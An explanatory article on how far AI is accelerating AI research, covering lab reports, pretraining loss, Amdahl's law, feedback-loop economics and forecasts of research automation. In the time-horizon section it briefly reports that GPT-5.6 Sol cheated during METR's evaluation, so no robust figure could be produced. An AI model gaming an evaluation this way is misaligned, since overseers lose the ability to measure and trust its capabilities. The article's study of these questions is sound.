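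There are still good reasons to take the verdict seriously. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its team had not expected a large acceleration, as thezvi points out, so it had not set out to confirm one. METR also dismissed the staff polls as very weak evidence, and its estimate of a twofold pace is far below the twelvefold gain the staff reported. However, a person's speed and a company's pace are different measures, so both could be high without being equal.

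### A steadier pace at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model includes a new assessment of how far the company has automated its own AI research, as thezvi notes. The company interviewed senior staff and examined its records of code changes. The share of changes that people delegated entirely to AI had risen from 7.5% to 11.9%. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still steered or contributed to about 88% of the changes.

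The report found no significant overall speed-up in the company's AI progress. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the report attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements seem to conflict, but both could be true. Kavukcuoglu may have been referring to newer work, since the interview came weeks later. AI could also be doing a lot to keep progress steady as the problems get harder, just as better chip-design tools may have helped sustain the growth in transistor numbers. The report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it is based on a more systematic review of the evidence than an interview is.

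The three companies' figures for the pace of progress differ considerably:

| Company | Measure | Reported pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, since October 2025 | 1.9 times its earlier rate |
| OpenAI | An internal version of the same index, since August 2025 | 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 since late 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index | Steady |

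OpenAI's figure amounts to a ratio of about 1.2. The differences may be real, since Anthropic might have found better ways to use its agents. But the companies chose different starting dates and comparisons. Anthropic's acceleration is also much clearer when the index includes unreleased models, so companies that count different models could report different trends even if they progressed equally fast.

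### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another measure of progress comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well its models predict the company's own code, using a sample kept out of training. The measure is the average loss per token:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

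Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave the first token before seeing it, *p*₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on up to *p*ₙ. A perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to get its groundbreaking results in mathematics with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Across these three models, the probability typically given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

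In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. Steady growth in computing would not explain the acceleration by itself. In a simple scaling law, each doubling of compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, so making the loss fall seven times as fast takes seven times as many doublings a year. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to start growing about 16,000-fold a year.

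But OpenAI's pretraining had not been improving steadily. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Over that period the company made most of its progress in later stages of training, especially by teaching models to reason before they answer. When it improved pretraining again, the gains from years of research and new computing power could have arrived within a few months, which would partly explain why loss fell quickly after barely changing for years.

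The shape of the curve may also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and that OpenAI acknowledges its sample of unseen text is small. Newer models also split text into different tokens from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could distort the comparison. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 180. A model that splits the passage into 200 tokens has an average loss of 0.90 per token, while one that uses 180 longer tokens has an average of 1.00 and so looks worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, a switch to longer tokens after GPT-4 could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the recent fall look more sudden.

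Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability because it leaves out the very large gains from reasoning and doesn't correspond to any particular task. Microsoft's AI chief says that scores are not directly comparable because companies test on different text, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

In a footnote to his post, Pachocki reports that AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's most recent models. This agrees with the account of the pretraining researcher who credited an agent with important ideas. It is more direct evidence about whether agents can do the creative part of research than any count of code or agent hours. But OpenAI has not described the contributions, so outsiders cannot judge how original they were or how much help the agents had.

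## Why faster tasks may not mean faster research

Agents can make coding many times faster without making research many times faster, because researchers also plan, wait for experiments and check results. The overall gain depends on how much of their time coding used to take, and on whether doing more coding can make up for doing less of the other work.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a computer gains when engineers speed up only part of its work. The same arithmetic applies to a research project. Suppose the project takes one unit of time, and agents do a fraction *p* of it *s* times as fast. That part now takes *p*/*s* and the rest still takes 1 − *p*, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

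*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If agents do 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, which makes it about 9.2 times as fast. If they do only 60% of the work at that speed, it takes 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 of the time and is about 2.5 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would raise the first speedup only to 10 times and would barely change the second. Once agents are fast, the share of the work they can do matters much more than further gains in speed.

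The law assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. Suppose a biologist spends 40 hours planning experiments and 60 hours analysing data, and an agent makes the analysis 100 times as fast. The same project now takes 40.6 hours. But she could keep working for 100 hours and do 100 times as much analysis. She might test ten explanations instead of one, or reanalyse old data to avoid an expensive experiment. The value of the extra analysis depends on how well it can replace other work.

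### Replacing one kind of work with another

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, two kinds of work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If σ is well above 1, one can largely replace the other. Kwa's July 2026 estimate of how much coding agents help Anthropic's researchers rests on this idea, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his analysis. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way,

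*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here *U* is the researcher's uplift, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, *g* is the factor by which AI raises the code produced per hour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. The formula assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other work.

The formula is undefined at σ = 1 because the exponent divides by zero, but it approaches *U* = *g*^β as σ approaches 1. In that limit, if researchers spent half their time coding (β = 0.5) and now code eight times as fast, their uplift is √8, or about 2.8. At σ = 0 the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with β in place of *p* and *g* in place of *s*, and the uplift is about 1.8. At σ = 2 it is 4.5.

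The amount of code a researcher produces need not rise by the same factor as the hourly speed, because the time spent coding also changes. If coding becomes five times as fast and goes from 50% of the working day to 80%, output rises eightfold. Kwa worked backwards from Anthropic's report of an eightfold rise in merged code. This table compares his results with the uplift if coding were eight times as fast per hour, in both cases with β = 0.5:

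| σ | Uplift if hourly speed rises eightfold | Hourly speed-up implied by eight times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Uplift implied by eight times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes because total output already reflects how much code researchers found worth writing. The figures also suggest that Amdahl's law is too pessimistic here. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most double their code output.

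This all assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers using AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for the extra lines would lower the uplift to about 2. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush suspects that useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold, which would make the uplift about 1.6. The value of β is also a guess. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, even eight times as much useful code would imply an uplift of only 1.9 at σ = 1.

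### Computing power and experiments

Faster researchers still need computers to test their ideas. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of AI research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. On that basis, an uplift of 2.83 for every researcher speeds up the company's research by a factor of only 1.77, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

That estimate assumes that σ between labour and computing power is 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. A simple model of this shift gives σ = 2.58, which means researchers can easily make up for scarce computing, for example by designing experiments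 more carefully.

However, AI models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the largest models became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour would add nothing without more experiments.

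The two models give very different predictions. Suppose labour and computing start out equally important, and agents multiply the labour by 100 while computing stays fixed. Research effort then rises about 35-fold if σ = 2.58, but not at all if σ = 0. The data can't settle which model is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing.

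Slow experiments are a similar bottleneck in laboratory science. AI as Normal Technology adds that some bottlenecks become visible only after others disappear. For example, few people saw the importance of energy supplies for data centres until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the centres.

### Research taste and human review

If agents choose poor projects, doing them faster mostly produces more poor results. In the shadow evaluations, agents ran hundreds of hours of experiments but drew conclusions from unsuitable data. A person with better taste could redirect the agents, but the project would then move only as fast as that person could follow it.

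Review can delay even good work. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced material for 45 potential papers and eight experimental programmes within weeks. One person would need more than seven months to review it all at three working days per paper or programme, which the two researchers consider short for a careful check. They also cite the survey of 637 scientists, which found that 46% of those whose work AI speeds up spend more than a quarter of the time they save checking its output.

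Colleagues also have to combine their work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a project that a team of 100 would finish fastest without AI. If agents make everyone ten times as productive, the fastest team has about 18 people, because each person produces more for the others to integrate. That team needs only a tenth as much total working time but finishes just 1.8 times as fast. The model's figures for coordination time are invented, but it illustrates how an organisation might complete many more projects without completing any one of them much sooner.

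### Human effort and the novel share of the work

In their introduction, Gusev and Bernal Neira cite Liang's paper for a broader claim, that human effort stays in proportion to the truly new share of the work, however capable agents become. Liang treats a task as *E* separate decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. People also have to check the output, correct errors and divide up the task. If each of these jobs grows with the size of the task, then

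human effort = (ν + *c*_v + *c*_c + *c*_d) × *E*

where the three *c* terms are the effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and dividing up the work. In Liang's simulations with 30% of decisions novel, a more reliable agent that fixed most of its own errors cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. Twice as large a task still took twice as much human effort.

The simulations were bound to show this proportionality because it follows from the assumptions, and Liang calls this step "essentially bookkeeping". Liang also notes that the proportionality would not hold if an agent learned during a task. For example, if the agent's chance of needing help were 1 at the first decision, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, it would need help about 7.5 times in 1,000 decisions and only 8.2 times in 2,000. Liang considers this kind of learning the most likely way for the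 argument to fail.

Liang's assumption that people must inspect at least a fixed fraction of the output is also open to doubt. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims agents accepted and publish the error rate. If 300 randomly chosen claims contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, whether the agents produced 3,000 claims or 300,000. A sample won't find every error, so it's a poor safeguard when one mistake could be disastrous, but it can be enough for ordinary research.

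Finally, ν depends on the agent. A decision that is novel to one model may be routine for its successor, so the formula doesn't set a permanent minimum for human effort.

### Automating the bottlenecks

Amdahl's law limits the gain only while agents can't do the remaining work. If the share of the work they can do 100 times as fast rises from 90% to 99%, the whole project goes from 9.2 to about 50 times as fast. Removing the last bottlenecks can therefore increase the project's speed by more than all the earlier automation did.

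There are signs that language models' research taste is improving in some respects but not others. Anthropic has compared Claude's choices of what to do next in AI research projects with those of its human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project, and newer models have not scored higher on TASTE, which tests judgement of whole proposals.

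Agents can also take over some of the review. Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarm built a program for certifying limits on the answers to optimisation problems, and reported success on 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit by agents found that the program accepted some invalid steps. After repairs, it certified 203. The agents caught the error before any person had looked at the work, though their earlier reviews had missed it. Adding more AI reviewers has limited benefit because similar models miss the same errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. Agents could miss many errors and still match human reviewers, who in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses planted in manuscripts.

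### Cheap attempts instead of good judgement

An agent with poor taste may still succeed by trying many ideas. Suppose an expert's ideas work 20% of the time and an agent's work 2% of the time. With 11 independent attempts, the agent has about a 20% chance of at least one success, the same as the expert has with one idea. With 100 attempts, it has an 87% chance. If each attempt costs a few dollars, the agent may be the better investment. In the zeta-zero run, two subagents succeeded in developing new ideas, which was enough even though 30 others failed.

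This strategy needs a reliable way to recognise success. If 5% of bad ideas pass the test, 100 attempts will produce about two real successes and five false ones, and somebody has to tell them apart. A proof checker is almost perfectly reliable, while a small experiment is much less so. The strategy is also impractical if each attempt requires a large training run or a clinical trial.

More attempts may also bring diminishing returns. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can only reach the low ones. Extra robots clear the lower branches sooner without reaching any higher. The comparison applies to running more copies of the same model, since a more capable model could reach higher.

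### Whether measured limits expire

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model at that time, not about later models. Past progress supports their argument. The first version of The AI Scientist, in 2024, needed people to write a template for each experiment, but the 2025 version did not. In November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a later set from the same project.

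But if supporters answer every failure by saying that the next model may succeed, no single failure can count against their argument. The argument is testable only if they predict a result, for example that a particular weakness will mostly disappear within two generations of models. Researchers would then repeat the same test on each generation, with the best available harness. If performance did not improve, that would count against the prediction.

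The existing evidence of this kind is mixed. Nearly all the large gains that Gusev and Bernal Neira list come from tests with automatic scoring. On TASTE, which scores answers against experts' opinions, newer models did no better. In the shadow evaluations, agents settled too early on one approach, and Epoch AI later saw newer models rely on their first attempt in its own research tasks. So a limit measured on one model can help predict the limits of the next, at least for open-ended work.

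A better test would repeat the shadow evaluations with new, unpublished questions for each generation of models. It would need about 20 questions per model to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 50%. If the success rate stayed flat over several generations while scores on automatic tests kept rising, that would be strong evidence that lack of research judgement is a lasting bottleneck.

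Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that progress could stop. If it does, they say, their forecast that agents will move far ahead of people would be wrong, but their claims about what current agents can do would still hold. They advise recording the model and date for every limitation and retesting it on newer models, which is sensible whether or not the trend continues.

### When acceleration sustains itself

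AI research has a feedback loop that most fields lack, because better models can help build the next ones. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to fully autonomous progress. With seven other economists, they chose to study "self-sustaining acceleration" instead. That term means that AI systems are enough to make AI progress accelerate, with no growth in the number of people, computing power or other outside inputs.

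Even fully automated research could slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition for self-sustaining progress as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. If each improvement leads to another that is 0.6 times as large, the effects add up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 times the original improvement and then die out. If the number is above 1, they keep growing. Feedback can therefore speed up progress a lot without sustaining itself, so METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled does not show that the number is above 1.

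Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three parts, and acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

Each part measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the return equals 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index and estimate the last part at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which requires an increase of roughly 15% per point.

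The actual gain per point appears to be smaller. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff had estimated, their productivity grew by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With Kwa's estimate of 2.5, the gain would be about 6% per point.

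An average can hide a recent increase, though. If the first eight points had each added 3% and the last eight 15%, productivity would still have risen nearly fourfold, but the loop would now be at the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold falls to about 7% and a 9% gain would exceed it. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that acceleration is not yet sustaining itself.

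Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and agents make one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls by only about half, as Amdahl's law predicts. Progress might also be confined to abilities that are easy to test, such as writing faster code, and have less effect on the wider economy. On the other hand, better AI brings in revenue that pays for more computers, which could relieve a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Cunningham say in their note that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

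*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that such models usually combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Improving efficiency alone leaves the tasks that still need people as a bottleneck, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks. For an intelligence explosion, both kinds of progress must therefore be fast enough, with a return above 1 for each.

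Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates have wide ranges that include values below 1. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations, and this share rose from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so it can't show whether they would stop the acceleration.

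Cunningham and colleagues consider how capability affects research effort the hardest part of the loop to measure, and they call for randomised trials of more capable models. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 30 November 2026) describes a pilot of such a trial. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Because everyone has an AI model and works on the same task, the design avoids the refusals and held-back tasks that undermined METR's earlier trial.

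## Forecasts of when expert research will be automated

Published dates for the automation of expert research run from 2027 to about 2050. Forecasters arrive at these dates by extending a measured trend, building a model, asking people inside AI companies or polling a panel. Much of the spread is because they are forecasting different events.

### The record of past forecasts

In 1958 Herbert Simon, later one of BACON's developers, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. They were eight, 28 or 58 years out, depending on which result counts. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but they devised the argument and the computer checked the cases. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s,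 without human help, though few people outside the field had heard of the conjecture. AI systems began to settle the most famous problems only in 2026. Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be chess champion by 1968. That prediction was easier to judge, and it came true 29 years late, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

In October 2025, OpenAI forecast that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026. The forecast looked less than a year ahead, and OpenAI was building, defining and grading the system itself. The forecast's success by OpenAI's own measure is therefore weak evidence that the company will meet its harder target for 2028.

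Some recent forecasts have been too cautious. Thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October was about 2, although its range goes down to 1.3.

### What METR's time horizon measures

Forecasters most often extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent using the model is expected to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

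METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks from those fields, and records how long the successful ones take. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* = *h*, the chance is 50%.

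The horizon has grown exponentially. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts it at about four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

The latest firm measurement, from spring 2026, is for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR has few tasks hard enough to test such a model, since only five of its 228 take a person 16 hours or more. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated and METR could not produce a robust figure. The human times are also uncertain for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks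 of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest.

Critics also object to the 50% success standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it a low standard because the main problem with these models is reliability. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which implies that *k* is about 1. On that curve, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of up to about 50 minutes. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar rate from a shorter starting length.

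### From 16 hours to a month-long project

If the doubling time is *D*, the wait for a longer horizon is

*D* × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, ten times Claude Mythos Preview's horizon. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is 435 days, so counting from April 2026, the horizon would reach a month of work in June 2027. Anthropic made a similar extrapolation in June 2026, from 12-hour tasks to tasks of several weeks by 2027, according to a Ukrainian news report, LB.ua's *Anthropic закликав скоординовано сповільнити розвиток ШІ через ризики його самовдосконалення* (2026).

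The same sum gives very different dates with other reasonable inputs. The last row uses Naam's estimate of what agents achieve on real tasks inside OpenAI, which he adjusted upwards to allow for vague requests and faulty tools:

| Starting point | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, April 2026 | January 2027 | June 2027 | January 2028 |
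| 4 hours at 80% success, April 2026 | July 2027 | March 2028 | February 2029 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success on real work, October 2026 | January 2029 | February 2030 | September 2031 |

Errors in measuring the horizon have a fairly small effect on the forecast. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut moves the forecast date for the month-long project back by about six weeks. Across the whole confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon, the June 2027 date moves at most eight months earlier or four months later.

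The choice of tasks matters much more. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program scores them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of them penalize mistakes, none involves other people or agents, and the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges many of these limits. It says its times correspond to how long a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project would take, and that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially but from very different levels. This evidence doesn't show that agents will reach a month-long horizon in open-ended research when they reach it in software. The agents in the shadow evaluations, for example, did not fail for lack of time.

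The growth rate could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes much of the recent pace to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Companies can't keep increasing it that fast once it uses a large share of their computing power, so the post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It also estimates that a horizon of about six months would double the speed of research inside AI companies. The pace of Anthropic's progress seems to have doubled when the longest measured horizon was still about two working days. Either the horizon understates what the newest unreleased models can do, or agents can speed up research a lot even though they can't finish long projects alone.

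In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* called it unlikely that agents would achieve 80% success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. Even if they did, it called full automation of AI research by then unlikely.

### A model with eight parameters

Forecasters can instead model how automation feeds back into research. The best-known attempt is the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. It was built by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. Thomas Kwa found that changing one parameter, which controls whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a smaller model he built that does not use the time horizon.

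Kwa assumes that in January 2026 AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research and development. The share is assumed to rise with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In this forecast, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and efficiency initially grows fivefold a year, so effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year.

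A simplified calculation shows roughly where 2032 comes from. If AI starts with a third of the work, the ratio of automated to human work is 0.5. This ratio grows about 2.5-fold a year, using a value near the middle of Kwa's range for how easily better models turn into more automation. It reaches 99, which means 99% automation, in just under six years, at the end of 2031. Kwa's full model also includes a slowdown in computing growth after 2029 and AI's contribution to research, and its median date is in 2032.

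The same calculation with other thresholds, and with the two ends of Kwa's range, gives these years:

| Share of AI R&D automated | Ratio grows 5.5-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 |
| 90% | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 99% | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 99.9% | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 |

In the middle column, the date differs by five years between 90% and 99.9%, even if forecasters agree about how AI will develop. For 99%, the date also varies by five years across the full range of beliefs about how fast automation spreads, though Kwa's model has other uncertain inputs.

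Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses and says the project took about 15 hours. Some of his assumptions are deliberately cautious, such as that AI never automates all of the work. The model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. If the last 1% of the work is mainly choosing projects and judging results, AI could automate the other 99% without automating what people usually mean by expertise.

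He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. A deliberate slowdown is a real possibility that extrapolation can't predict. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

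### Targets and expectations inside the laboratories

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target can affect the outcome, because the company directs money and staff towards it, but it also helps attract investors and recruits. OpenAI says it is making strong progress, but it has not published a test that outsiders could use in 2028 to decide whether it succeeded.

Some laboratory staff expect big changes sooner. Gladstone AI, a company that studies catastrophic risks from AI, interviewed people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere for an October 2026 report. The interviewees expected full recursive self-improvement to begin in 3 to 12 months (January to October 2027), according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*. The Chinese news report *谷歌布林重磅发声* (ifeng, 2026) attributes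 this view to most interviewees and omits the word "full".

"Recursive self-improvement" can mean either any feedback from AI into AI development or full autonomy. In the loose sense, it began years ago. John Thickstun of Cornell University points out in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. In the strict sense, AI would have to make the contributions to model training that METR found it could not yet make alone at Anthropic.

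Insiders' views deserve some weight because they use models that outsiders haven't seen. But insiders may mistake a rapid improvement in their own work for an improvement in the whole process, as METR's trials with developers showed. Gladstone's founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, argue that the United States should prepare to enforce an international slowdown, according to Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, so their report supports a case they were already making. In the same week, Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon rated the risk from AI-driven acceleration as low for now.

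The Attack Surface describes another set of interviews, in which AI researchers had no consensus on whether current trends will continue until AI matches human AI researchers. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected that they will. Nearly all the interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development, but they disagreed about whether the improvements would compound.

### Panels of forecasters

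Forecasting panels reduce the influence of any one person and can include people with no stake in AI companies. They often include superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events.

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029. The pace would count as tripled if effective compute grew as much in a two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

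Both groups then assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' stayed at about 20%, so sharing that assumption removed most of the gap. They still disagreed about the consequences. The experts gave every extreme event on the list, such as the world's energy use halving or doubling in a year, a median chance of over 18%, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. This gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. With 18 people, one or two unusual answers can shift a median, but a difference this large is probably not due to chance.

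The Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel gave much later dates for a broader milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050, assuming the milestone is reached this century. The superforecasters gave about an 80% chance that it will be.

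The panel also forecast METR's measurements, and its forecasts already look too low. It expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours. By Naam's estimate, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May, had a horizon of four hours, so it had passed that level before the institute published the forecast. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2028. If the trend has held, some model passed eight hours in 2026, though METR would struggle to measure a horizon that long.

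This is weak evidence that the panel's distant dates are also too late. People can underestimate progress on software tests and still be right that law, management or teaching will take decades. The wording of the questions also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of an earlier question that asked people to predict other people's judgement, according to a note in its *Introducing LEAP*.

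### Different definitions and different beliefs

The main dates refer to five different events:

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI's interviewees | Recursive self-improvement begins | 2027 |
| OpenAI | Target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 (superforecasters); 2030 (experts) |
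| Kwa's model | 99% of AI R&D automated | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2047 (superforecasters); 2050 (experts) |

The institute's panel is the best source for separating differences in definition from differences in belief, because the same people dated two events. The experts' medians for the two events are 20 years apart, while experts and superforecasters differ by only two or three years on either event. In this panel, the choice of event therefore matters far more than which of the two groups is asked. The medians hide a lot of disagreement within each group, however. The public's median for the eight-hour tasks was 2037, nine years after the superforecasters'.

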